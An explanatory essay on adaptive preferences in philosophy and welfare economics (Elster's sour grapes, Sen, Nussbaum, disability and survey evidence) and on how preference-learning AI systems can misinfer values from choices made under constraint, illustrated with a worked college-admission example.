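# Adaptive preferences and the problem they pose for AI built to satisfy human preferences

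## What is an adaptive preference, and why does it trouble the view that welfare is getting what you want?

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person has because of what she believes is or is not available to her. The usual example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who finds that he cannot reach some ripe grapes and leaves saying that they were sour anyway. He stopped wanting the grapes because he learned that he could not have them. Some authors use the term only for preferences that are also bad for the person who has them.

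Adaptive preferences matter because much of economics and moral philosophy uses people's preferences to measure how well they are doing. On the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. As *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* makes explicit, a preference is satisfied when its content comes true, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. Welfarism is the further claim that welfare is the only thing to consider when comparing states of affairs. Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe utilitarianism as welfarism combined with adding up everybody's welfare and choosing actions by their consequences.

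The same theory also appears in AI design. A preference-based AI target is the goal, set for an AI system, of satisfying the preferences of one or more people. A system could meet this target perfectly and still leave the fox without grapes.

### How the mechanism works

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named the phenomenon in a chapter of the same 1982 volume, and a slightly different version became the central part of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He asks why satisfying people's wants should decide what is just when those wants may come from a process that has already settled the matter. A utilitarian sees no loss in keeping the fox in the fable from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks so because he was convinced that he would not get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

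Economists call the options open to a person her feasible set. Wanting many things outside it is hard to live with, and people find relief through what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance. In Elster's account, this is a causal process that goes on "behind my back", more like a drive than a decision. It usually works by making people think less of what they can't have, and it tends to overshoot, leaving them meeker than their circumstances require.

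Character planning, Elster's name for deliberately shaping one's own wants to fit what is possible, can have much the same result as adaptive preference formation. He associates it with the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza. A person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and tries to change what she wants. She is more likely to raise her opinion of what she has than to lower her opinion of what she lacks. Elster's example is a man in a less than perfect marriage, who can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Elster does not object to the second course, which he thinks can raise a person's welfare without reducing her autonomy.

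In precommitment, people limit their options because of a preference they already have, whereas in adaptation they narrow their preferences to fit the options available. Some people, for example, marry to make it harder to leave on a whim. Elster admits that precommitment can turn into adaptation when a couple's wish to stay together survives only because they have made leaving difficult.

Learning from experience is harder to tell apart from adaptation. Suppose a farm labourer moves reluctantly to the city and comes to prefer it. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster's test is to imagine sending him back. If his old preference returns, he had adapted; if he goes on missing the city, he had learned something. This is only a rule of thumb, since addictions are hard to reverse too. The distinction matters to a utilitarian, who can reasonably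 give extra weight to the preferences of someone who has tried both lives, but not if those preferences change with every move.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but the subjects become content because of their own need for relief, not because their contentment benefits the rulers.

### A test for autonomous preferences

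We can't tell from a preference alone how it came about, so Elster looks for indirect evidence. One sign that a person's options haven't shaped her wants is that she wants things she can't get. The larger the feasible set, and the further her wants go beyond it, the less likely it is that the set has shaped them. If what she wants most is something she can get, her options may have shaped that preference, though the same would be true of a Stoic who had deliberately learned to want only what was available.

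Elster then proposes, "quite tentatively", a formal condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets. Write x P₁ y when the person strictly prefers x to y while her options are S₁, and x P₂ y when she does so while they are S₂. If her preferences are autonomous, there should be no pair of options for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

The options x and y may be anything she can rank, whether or not she can have it. The condition forbids only the reversal of a strict preference, from strictly preferring x to y to strictly preferring y to x. A preference may still become indifference, since nobody needs fine distinctions among things she will never get, and indifference may become a preference.

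Elster applies the condition to the fox's preferences among other fruit. If the fox prefers raspberries to strawberries, that preference should not reverse when he gives up on the grapes. The condition can also be applied to the grapes themselves. At first the fox strictly prefers eating them to going without. He fails the condition if he would now refuse them when offered, because he then strictly prefers going without, but he passes if he has merely become indifferent. The fox in the fable calls the grapes sour, which suggests that he fails. But a fox who became indifferent through the same blind drive would pass, so the condition is at best necessary for autonomy, not sufficient.

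In one of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. He fails Elster's test because he has reversed strict preferences. If he had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment while still ranking both above being a guard, Elster would have called it "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

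### Two objections to utilitarianism

If people's wants adapt without limit, so that they come to prefer whatever they get, then, as the philosopher Richard Holton puts it in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, whatever we do will satisfy them, and we cannot use the theory to decide what to do. Unlimited adaptation is an extreme case, and how far deprived people really adapt is an empirical question. But the objection requires much less adaptation than that. If the labourer prefers the city when he is in the city and the country when he is in the country, his preferences are already useless for deciding where he should live.

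This difficulty applies to ordinal utilitarianism, which uses only people's rankings. A cardinal utilitarian, who thinks welfare comes in amounts, can compare the labourer's total satisfaction in the country and in the city, given the wants he has in each place. Elster's second objection is that this comparison sometimes gives the wrong answer. In Holton's version, the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however good he was at making the best of things.

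Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Here x is pre-industrial society, y is the industrial society that followed it, and z is a possible society that spreads the benefits of industry more widely. Elster supposes that living in y gives people new wants. The figures below are invented to fit his assumptions.

| Society | Total satisfaction, by the old wants | Total satisfaction, by the new wants |
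|---|---|---|
| x (pre-industrial) | 10 | 3 |
| y (industrial) | 6 | 8 |
| z (industrial, benefits more widely spread) | 7 | 12 |

People ranked x first under their old wants, but under their new wants they rank z above y and y above x. The ordinal utilitarian has no way to choose between these rankings. The cardinal utilitarian compares people's welfare in x, judged by the wants they had then (10), with their welfare in y, judged by the wants they have now (8), and must conclude that industrialisation was a mistake. Elster finds this unacceptable. People in y are frustrated because they have stopped fitting their hopes to a narrow life, and he holds that a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of welfare. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought the old rural existence was cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

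Elster grants that people may really have been better off in x. So someone could accept everything he says about the case and still believe that welfare is getting what you want, as long as she gave up welfarism and allowed that autonomy counts too. Holton's gloss, that the fox himself *does better* with the grapes, is a stronger claim about welfare, and the Industrial Revolution case does not establish it.

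Elster also admits that frustration may come from inflated expectations rather than new wants, and that a utilitarian could fairly dismiss that kind of frustration as irrational. He draws on *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army in the Second World War, which found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes. Elster suggests that the soldiers may instead have been released from adaptive preferences, but he concedes that hopes and wants reinforce each other, which makes the two kinds of frustration hard to tell apart.

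Philippe Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, noticed that the example also conflicts with Elster's own test. People who ranked x above y now rank y above x, which is the reversal the test forbids, yet Elster counts the change as a gain in autonomy because what people now want most is beyond their reach. Elster gives these rankings for society as a whole, and a majority can change sides without any individual reversing a strict preference, if enough people become indifferent. But he describes people who were happier before they got their new things and would now be miserable without them, which sounds like individuals reversing their preferences. Mongin adds that the example requires pre-industrial people to have opinions about a society they could hardly have imagined.

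### What autonomy has to mean

Both the test and the second objection depend on autonomy, which Elster never defines. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), he writes that autonomous preferences are those that irrelevant causal processes have not shaped, but immediately calls this "a singularly unhelpful explanation". In *Sour Grapes*, he treats autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever remains once the irrational mechanisms on his list are removed. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is to decide which mechanisms belong on the list, and the list is Elster's only account of autonomy.

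Colburn also thinks that Elster cannot explain why character planning is better than adaptation. Calling adaptation "causal" does not help, because planning has causes too. Calling it unconscious does not help either, because hunger and tiredness also give us desires without conscious effort, and nobody thinks the worse of those desires. It is also not enough that in planning a higher-order preference (a preference about what to prefer) governs the lower ones, because the higher-order preference can be the suspect one. Colburn cites the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes because her upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient.

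His repair starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Covert influence undermines autonomy. A preference is covertly influenced when its explanation has to stay hidden from the person, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and viewers come out wanting ice cream and thinking they want it for its taste. A viewer who learns of the trick may still want some, but she has either found a reason of her own or begun to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, if the fox saw that he thought the grapes sour only because they were high on the vine, he could not go on thinking so for that reason. Character planning is not covert influence, because the planner knows why her wants are changing.

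This gives Elster the principle he lacked, though Colburn acknowledges that it persuades only those who share his conception of autonomy. Tore Sandven, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), denies that adjusting one's desires to what is possible is incompatible with autonomy. Colburn's account also counts rather few preferences as troubling, since many poor people can say exactly why they have stopped hoping for more, and their resignation is therefore not covert.

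### Contented deprivation

Sen's argument directly challenges the measure of welfare and does not depend on autonomy. In *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Cambridge lectures, Sen notes that economists use "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or choice. They also treat utility either as the thing that has value or as a way of valuing other things, such as goods.

Sen first considers the view that happiness is what has value. He asks whether we can believe that a person who is "poor, exploited, overworked, and ill", but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot, is doing well just because he is happy. Sen accepts that happiness is worth having but denies that it is the only thing worth having, because a person's standard of living cannot be independent of the life he actually leads. In other writings, Sen uses a beggar without hope, a subdued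 housewife and a slave as examples of the same problem.

Happiness is no better as a measure of what a person values. She can say without contradiction that she still values something, doesn't have it, and has learned to be happy without it. Her happiness reflects how she has coped, even though she values the thing as much as before.

That leaves desire, which looks closer to valuing, but Sen argues that it is at most evidence of value. "I desire it because I value it" makes sense, while "I value it because I desire it" is a baffling thing to say about most of what matters to us. Circumstances also distort this evidence. Desiring helps keep our aspirations viable, so feasibility affects, in a phrase of Sen's that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Sen and Williams make a similar point about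 freedom, which a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire. A destitute woman who does not desire a decent house may still see value in one.

Moving from happiness to desire-fulfilment therefore doesn't solve the welfare economist's problem. Someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can score high on both scales, because she takes pleasure in small things and wants little else. On either scale, she would then absurdly count as better off than a discontented rich man.

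Sen's argument is strongest when people still value what they have stopped desiring, because the preference theorist has then plainly measured the wrong thing. It is weaker when someone's conditioning is so complete that he neither desires nor values a better life. The argument then depends entirely on Sen's question of whether we can *possibly* believe that he is doing well, and a determined preference theorist will answer that we can. Most people will be reluctant to agree with her, but their reluctance is an intuition, and Sen has no further premise to support it. The preference theorist's more promising answer is to count only informed preferences, those that a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.

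### Preferences as a basis for political principles

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum asks the narrower question of when existing preferences are a good guide to the basic principles that a constitution should guarantee. One of her central cases is Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She fiercely defended her bodily integrity but protested about none of this. She saw the wages and the housework as simply how things were, not as wrongs.

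Nussbaum uses the term "subjective welfarism" for the view that every existing preference counts equally. On this view, Jayamma's acceptance of the wage structure is a reason not to change it. Nussbaum also met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had been severely malnourished and had lacked reliable clean water, but had felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Subjective welfarism implies that they did not need clean water before the programme. Nussbaum objects that such a theory makes radical criticism of unjust institutions impossible, because the institutions help to produce the preferences that are then used to justify them.

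She puts capabilities in the place of preferences. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something of value. Her list has ten:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Governments owe their citizens the opportunity, but citizens may decline to use it. For example, a woman who has enough food may still fast. Nussbaum thinks this weakens the charge of paternalism but does not fully answer it, because the list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves.

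Nussbaum's notion of an adaptive preference therefore differs from Elster's, which concerns only how a preference came about. For Nussbaum, as Robeyns reads her, it is a preference not to have something on the list, when injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed that preference. Jayamma knew why she wasted no energy on her wages, so her resignation looks open in Colburn's sense. It is far from clear that her resignation is faulty under his version of Elster's theory, but it is under Nussbaum's.

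Desire plays a small part in how Nussbaum justifies her list. She rejects what she calls platonism, the view that people's wants are irrelevant to what is good, because it ignores what they have learned from experience. The women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes ("We are cleaner now", they told her) and would not have chosen to go back, and she thinks this should count for something. She expects people's informed desires to largely match her list, and treats that agreement as secondary support for it. She derives the list itself from an independent argument about what a human life needs. She doubts that informed desire could replace that argument, because any procedure we would accept for correcting desires already assumes some ideas about the good.

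## Do deprived people really adapt, and who may call a preference distorted?

The best-known evidence that Sen cites is a health survey from Bengal. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health questioned villagers near Calcutta, including many widows and widowers (Lal and Seal, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, 1949). Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), citing Sen, reports that only 2.5 per cent of the widows called their health "ill" or "indifferent", against 48.5 per cent of the widowers. Nussbaum, as quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, gives 45.6 per cent for the widowers. On either figure, the widows rated their health much better than the widowers did, although widows were generally worse nourished.

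A widow who did not call herself ill may have felt content despite her poor health. She may have felt as bad as the widowers but kept the word "ill" for something worse. Or she may have stopped wanting better health.

Sen's argument against measuring welfare by happiness works only if deprived people's feelings have really changed, and his argument against measuring it by desire-fulfilment works only if their desires have changed. If the widows just used the survey's words differently, they may have been as unhappy as the widowers and wanted health just as much, and both theories would then count them as badly off. That would be a serious problem for anyone who allocates doctors by survey, but not an objection to either theory of welfare.

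Later Indian research makes the verbal explanation hard to dismiss. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) compared older people's ratings of their own health in a 1995–96 survey with objective signs of disability and illness. It found that the region where a woman lived generally affected how she perceived her health. Researchers can correct for such differences with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people whose health every respondent rates. If two respondents rate the same imaginary person differently, they are using the scale differently. *‘In general, how do you feel today?’* (Hirve, 2014) applied this method to Indians aged 50 and over, but nobody used it in Singur.

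The Singur pattern is also absent from newer national data. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri, 2014) used a 2004 survey and found 13 per cent more illness among older widows than among older widowers. But respondents reported particular illnesses instead of grading their health, so the difference from Singur may be due as much to the question asked as to the sixty years between the surveys.

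### Happiness after a change in fortune

Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman made adaptation famous with *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). They interviewed 22 lottery winners, a comparison group of 22 people who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents, and asked them to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, although people often cite the study as proof that we get used to anything. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not see whether anyone's happiness had fallen and then recovered.

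Larger studies over longer periods have found less adaptation. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had not won them.

Richard Lucas's *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007) used two panel studies, which question the same people every year. Lucas followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in Britain for somewhat shorter periods. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop relative to the ordinary differences between people, and recovered little afterwards.

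*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) found little evidence that people got used to being poor. It used data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, and less satisfied still when their poverty was deeper.

These results are evidence against the view that the poor are generally content, but they don't test the cases Sen describes. A panel study can detect adaptation when someone loses what she had. Sen is concerned with someone who has been hungry and subordinate since childhood, and so has no better period to compare with the present.

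Barr and Clark (2010), in *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?*, come closer to measuring adaptation by asking people what they think anyone needs to get by and to live well. People with less income and less education thought that less was necessary. But people who had more ill or disabled people around them thought that more health was necessary to get by. Low standards for income could lead a poor woman to call her income adequate without feeling any better about it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who think they need more may work harder to earn it.

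### Has anyone stopped wanting anything?

All of these studies measured satisfaction or standards. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent (2020) came closer to measuring preferences in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?*, six experiments with 1,304 participants. In the basic design, they randomly told people that they had done well or badly in a practice round, then asked how happy a top score would make them. Those told they had done badly expected less happiness from it. But when the experimenters gave everyone a top score, this group was as happy as the rest.

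So the participants had wrongly talked down success, much as the fox talked down the grapes, and they enjoyed it as soon as they had it. Hugh Breakey describes this kind of change in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, where he tries to work out what Elster had in mind. He suggests that people often hide a desire by dwelling on the faults of what they can't get, and drop the pretence once they can get it. The participants were not deprived, though, and a test score is a small thing to give up. The experiments show that the mechanism exists, but not how much of a poor person's outlook it explains.

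Breakey distinguishes this from two changes that are easy to confuse with it. In resignation, a person still wants something but no longer thinks her desire gives anyone a reason to act, because she has learned from experience that she is helpless or doesn't matter. In what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, she gives up the desire itself because it was making her miserable. He suggests that widespread powerlessness tends to produce resignation. If so, many of the people in Sen's examples are a smaller problem for the preference-satisfaction theory than they seem, because a resigned woman still has an unsatisfied desire and so counts as badly off under the theory.

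H. E. Baber extends this argument in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), arguing that choosing the best of several bad options does not show that someone's preferences have changed. On this reading, Jayamma, Nussbaum's brick-kiln labourer, puts up with her wages because protesting would do her more harm than good. She would take equal pay if anyone offered it, so the preference theorist can say that her situation is bad because she isn't getting what she prefers.

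This reply is good where it applies, and it probably applies often, but it doesn't cover someone who would turn down the better option if offered it. The surveys and panel studies provide little evidence about how many such people there are. The evidence for changed desires is mostly fieldwork like Nussbaum's in Andhra Pradesh, and even there, the fact that people didn't complain about dirty water doesn't show that they preferred it.

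### What is wrong with adapting?

Some people may really have changed what they want, but Donald Bruckner denies that this makes their preferences irrational. His test, which Breakey quotes, is whether the person would endorse the preference if she examined it. She must be able to keep the preference autonomously, even if she didn't acquire it that way. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practice tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game, so stopping her from playing would harm her, however she came to love it.

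It is hard to decide what should count as reflection. Bruckner concedes that some kinds are not enough, since people can endorse plainly irrational things on reflection, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Many possible standards lie between these two. A woman whose family has taught her since childhood that she is worth less than her brothers may examine her modest wants carefully and approve of them all, because she judges them by the same belief that produced them.

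Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), concludes that troubling preferences are not troubling because they are adaptive. Much of the support for this comes from undisputed examples. Nussbaum accepts that an adult who has given up her childhood hope of becoming the world's best opera singer has adapted and is none the worse for it. Preferences can also be troubling without adaptation to scarcity. If a woman believes that she deserves less than her brothers, the belief is equally worrying whether she formed it because her family was poor or because a rich family raised her to believe it, though scarcity did not shape what she wanted in the rich family.

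If Dorsey is right, a critic who wants to discount a preference has to say what else is wrong with it, which usually means saying what is good for people. Disabled people have particular reason to be wary of outsiders who make that judgment.

### The disability paradox

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders assume such lives are undesirable. This finding is compatible with the lasting losses Lucas found. Someone can be less satisfied than she was before an accident and still be satisfied, and someone born with a disability has no earlier level of satisfaction to fall from.

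There is a paradox here only if the outsiders are right about what these lives are like. A theorist who is sure the outsiders are right can dismiss the answers as adaptive preferences, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum's theory commits her to doing so. As Begon describes the argument, Barnes reads Nussbaum as treating physical disability as the lack of one or more basic goods, such as bodily health. Someone who prefers her disabled life therefore prefers a life without something on Nussbaum's list of basic goods. Nussbaum must either take that good off the list or treat the preference as unreliable, and Barnes expects her to treat it as unreliable. The theory may also be circular. Nussbaum wants people with reliable preferences to agree on the list, but if a preference is reliable only when it fits the list, the people who might have corrected the list have no say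 in it.

Begon thinks Barnes is partly right and proposes separating two charges that the word "adaptive" combines. One is that a preference is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own interests. The other is only that it is a poor guide to what society owes her. The second can apply without the first, as with the Singur widows. Drawing on the philosopher Serene Khader, Begon suggests that a widow may go hungry because she cares more about her children than herself, or because well-fed children can look after her later. She may understand her interests perfectly well, but it doesn't follow that a health service should treat the widowers first.

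This answers much of the charge of paternalism, because a government can guarantee medical care without telling anyone that she has misjudged her own life. But it works only for people who reject welfarism. If what someone is owed depends entirely on how well off she is, then a reliable judge of her own welfare is also a reliable judge of what she is owed. Some of Barnes's worry also remains, because someone has to decide which opportunities everybody should have, and if a disabled woman thinks one of them is unimportant, her opinion may still not count.

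### Deliberation and respect

Khader accepts that we need some idea of a good life but wants to keep it vague and let the people concerned fill it in. By her definition, which Ann Cudd quotes in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we believe that she might change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions. The definition does not require irrationality or a lack of autonomy.

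Khader advises development workers to talk with a woman before deciding that anything is wrong with what she wants. She may be making the best of her situation without preferring it, as Baber suspects. Someone may have forced a trade-off on her. For example, a wife who agrees to unprotected sex despite the risk of HIV may be protecting her income and her physical safety. Or the workers may not recognise that she is living well because her way of life is unfamiliar to them.

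Critics object that any such intervention is paternalistic, and that outsiders will impose their own culture. Khader replies that the woman helps to decide both the aim and the means, and that a minimal idea of flourishing leaves room for cultural differences. Her reply is persuasive if the woman wants to flourish. Khader admits that some people do not, and that they are the hard cases for her theory.

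Khader allows that a preference can be both adaptive and rational, in which case outsiders should change the woman's conditions and leave the preference alone. Cudd asks why such a preference should be called adaptive at all, when the only trouble is that the woman had to choose under bad conditions. Cudd also thinks that Khader rejects talk of lost autonomy for the wrong reason. Telling people that their culture has taken away their autonomy may be insulting or ineffective, but it could still be true.

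In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Rosa Terlazzo (2014) bases her objection on two kinds of respect that we owe to everyone. We show a person primary recognition respect when we let her live by her own convictions. Nussbaum manages this, because she offers opportunities without forcing anyone to take them. But a state that leaves a woman alone can still officially refuse to recognise what she values as worth valuing, and it then fails to show her what Terlazzo calls secondary recognition respect. Terlazzo thinks any account that defines adaptive preferences by an objective human good has this fault, including Khader's. Deliberation reduces the fault but doesn't remove it, because Khader's definition still makes some answers wrong before the conversation starts.

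Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tests for adaptive preferences by looking at the options a person had rather than at what she prefers. If her options were too poor, her circumstances have left her without enough autonomy. No way of life fails this test merely because of its content, so a woman who had adequate options can pass even if she chooses a life that Nussbaum would find stunted. Somebody still has to decide which options are adequate, and a list of them could easily resemble Nussbaum's. But telling a woman that her options were too poor criticizes her society, and she can accept that criticism without thinking less of herself.

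### A mother who eats last

Suppose a woman gives her sons the larger share of the food, goes hungry herself and says she wants it that way. The verdicts below apply each author's test to her, but they depend on details this description omits, above all whether there is enough food for everyone.

| Author | If food is short | If there is now plenty and she still eats last |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Her preference is suspect only if her ranking reversed when her options shrank | Her ranking has stayed the same, so there is no sign of adaptation |
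| Bruckner | Her preference is rational if she would endorse it on reflection | The same |
| Khader | This is a forced trade-off: get the family more food | Talk to her about it, since she may change her mind |
| Terlazzo | Her options were too poor, whatever she chose | Her preference stands if her options are now adequate |

To apply Elster's test carefully, we have to ask a woman to rank the same two arrangements in hard times and in good ones: a full meal for everyone, or a full meal for the boys and scraps for her. If she prefers the full meal for everyone even when food is short, she is making the best of things, as Baber would say. If she strictly prefers the scraps in hard times and the full meal for everyone in good ones, she has adapted. If she prefers the scraps in both, the test does not count her preference as adaptive, although a habit can easily outlast the scarcity that produced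 it.

Khader and Terlazzo disagree most sharply over a mother who goes hungry in a house with plenty of food. Suppose she has her own income, knows that women don't need less food than men, and could leave. Terlazzo's test then gives no reason to call her preference adaptive. Khader would still consider her hunger incompatible with basic flourishing, and would see a reason to raise the preference with her because she formed it when her circumstances were worse. Khader seems right that a friend would say something, but it is less obvious that a development agency should if the woman has already thought about it and given her answer.

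Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, treats the household as a place where people both cooperate and bargain, and proposes that someone who attaches less value to her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal. The modesty of the mother in the example therefore helps keep the shares unequal. Sen also distinguishes her well-being from her success in achieving her aims, since she may succeed in keeping her sons well fed and still be malnourished. And if she has daughters who also go without so that their brothers can eat, her endorsement of the arrangement does not establish that it is acceptable for them.

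## What does an AI learn from choices made under constraint, and can it correct for the constraint?

To judge whether a preference is adaptive, we need to know what options the person has, and often what she wanted before she had to make do with them. An AI system built to satisfy her preferences may lack this information, since it usually has only a record of her choices or her answers to questions. Value learning means inferring from such evidence what people want or value, so that an AI system can act on it.

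One method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this rule, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

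The other common method is learning from human ratings. For example, people compare two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that preferences are an unreliable guide for AI because they adapt. He takes this point from Sen and adds that an AI system responding to such preferences would act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

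*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) restates the problem in terms of why preferences change. If a person's preferences change because she has learned something, an AI system has a reason to follow the new ones, since they are better informed. But preferences that change because she has adapted to an oppressive environment are no better informed than the old ones, and it is unclear which the system should follow.

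The evidence that deprived people's desires really change is thin, and neither paper adds to it. But constraints can mislead a learning system even if nobody's desires change.

### A college that does not admit women

Value learning needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. The usual one is that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(c′))

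Here U(c) is what option c is worth to the person, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. The sum runs over every option c′ she could have chosen, so using the formula requires knowing her feasible set. Rawat and Rust show that economists who study sequences of choices independently arrived at the same formula.

As an illustration, suppose that a woman originally values college at 10, tailoring at 4 and farm work at 2, but the college does not admit women. If β is 1, the probability that she picks tailoring is

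e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) ≈ 0.88.

College does not appear in this calculation because she can't choose it, so she would pick tailoring 88 per cent of the time whether college was worth 10 to her or nothing.

Three hypothetical AI systems try to learn what she wants. The careful learner knows that the college is closed to her. It learns how much she prefers tailoring to farm work, but after 100 choices its beliefs about the value of college are the same as at the start.

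The mistaken learner learns from the same choices but treats college as an option she had. For simplicity, suppose it is told how much she values the other two options. It then has to infer a value for college that is consistent with her never choosing it.

| Supposed value of college | Probability of one choice without college | Probability of 100 choices without college |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | less than 10⁻²⁵⁵ |
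| 4 | 53% | about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 1 | 96% | about 0.01 |
| 0 | 98% | about 0.20 |
| −2 | 99.8% | about 0.80 |

This learner rules out the true value of 10 and treats even a value of 1 as doubtful. Lower values always fit the data better, so only the learner's initial assumptions keep its estimate from falling further.

The late learner asks her directly to choose between college and tailoring, but only after she has adapted and come to value college at 1. She picks tailoring 95 per cent of the time. After enough questions, the learner confidently records a low value for college, which correctly describes what she now wants.

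Suppose each learner could get the college to admit her. The careful learner has a reason to ask her about college or simply to get her admitted, since college might be worth a great deal to her and she could always stay with tailoring. The mistaken learner, by its own estimate, has no reason to get her admitted. If someone else did, and she had not adapted, she would enrol almost at once, which would show that the learner was wrong. Its mistake keeps it from collecting that evidence itself.

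The late learner's estimate also gives no reason to open the college, and opening it would probably not change that estimate, because she would choose college only about 4 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 to her. The learner is right about what she wants now, so it has made a mistake only if her earlier preference still counts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests that it does, warning that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent her longer-term commitments. But the two preferences are hard to compare. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that the economist John Harsanyi's account of welfare under changing tastes has to assume that a person's judgments before and after the change are on the same scale. Without that assumption, we can't say that her old 10 for college is more than her present 4 for tailoring.

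The mistaken learner shows why the problem is wider for AI than for theories of welfare. As Baber argued, the preference-satisfaction theory can handle people who are only making the best of bad options, but the mistaken learner misreads those same people.

### What choices leave open

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

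They tested the effect with simulated people who chose paths across a grid containing lava. A robot tried to infer each person's reward function from her path, using either the right set of possible paths or a wrong one. In the case that matches the college example, the robot's set contained every path the person could take plus some she couldn't, including the best one. Here the wrong set typically did no harm, because it didn't shift the robot's beliefs enough to change its plan. But it did enough harm in some trials that the average loss was 0.23 compared with a robot that used the right set.

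These robots also tended to be underconfident, whereas the mistaken learner is far too confident. The difference probably comes from the set-up. A few features, such as lava and length, determined the value of every path, so even a correctly informed robot learned something about paths the person could not take. In the college example, the choice between tailoring and farm work provides no information about college.

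The average loss was much larger, at 2.06, when the person also had options the robot didn't know about. Her choice could then be the worst one in the robot's set, and the robot concluded that she wanted the opposite of what she wanted. An outsider's model of a poor household could easily contain both errors, by including a college that is really closed and leaving out a loan from a cousin.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. This helps if the person's best option was available to her, but it is a mistake for people whose best options are closed to them. Their other suggestion, that the robot could ask the person what she was able to choose, suits the college case better.

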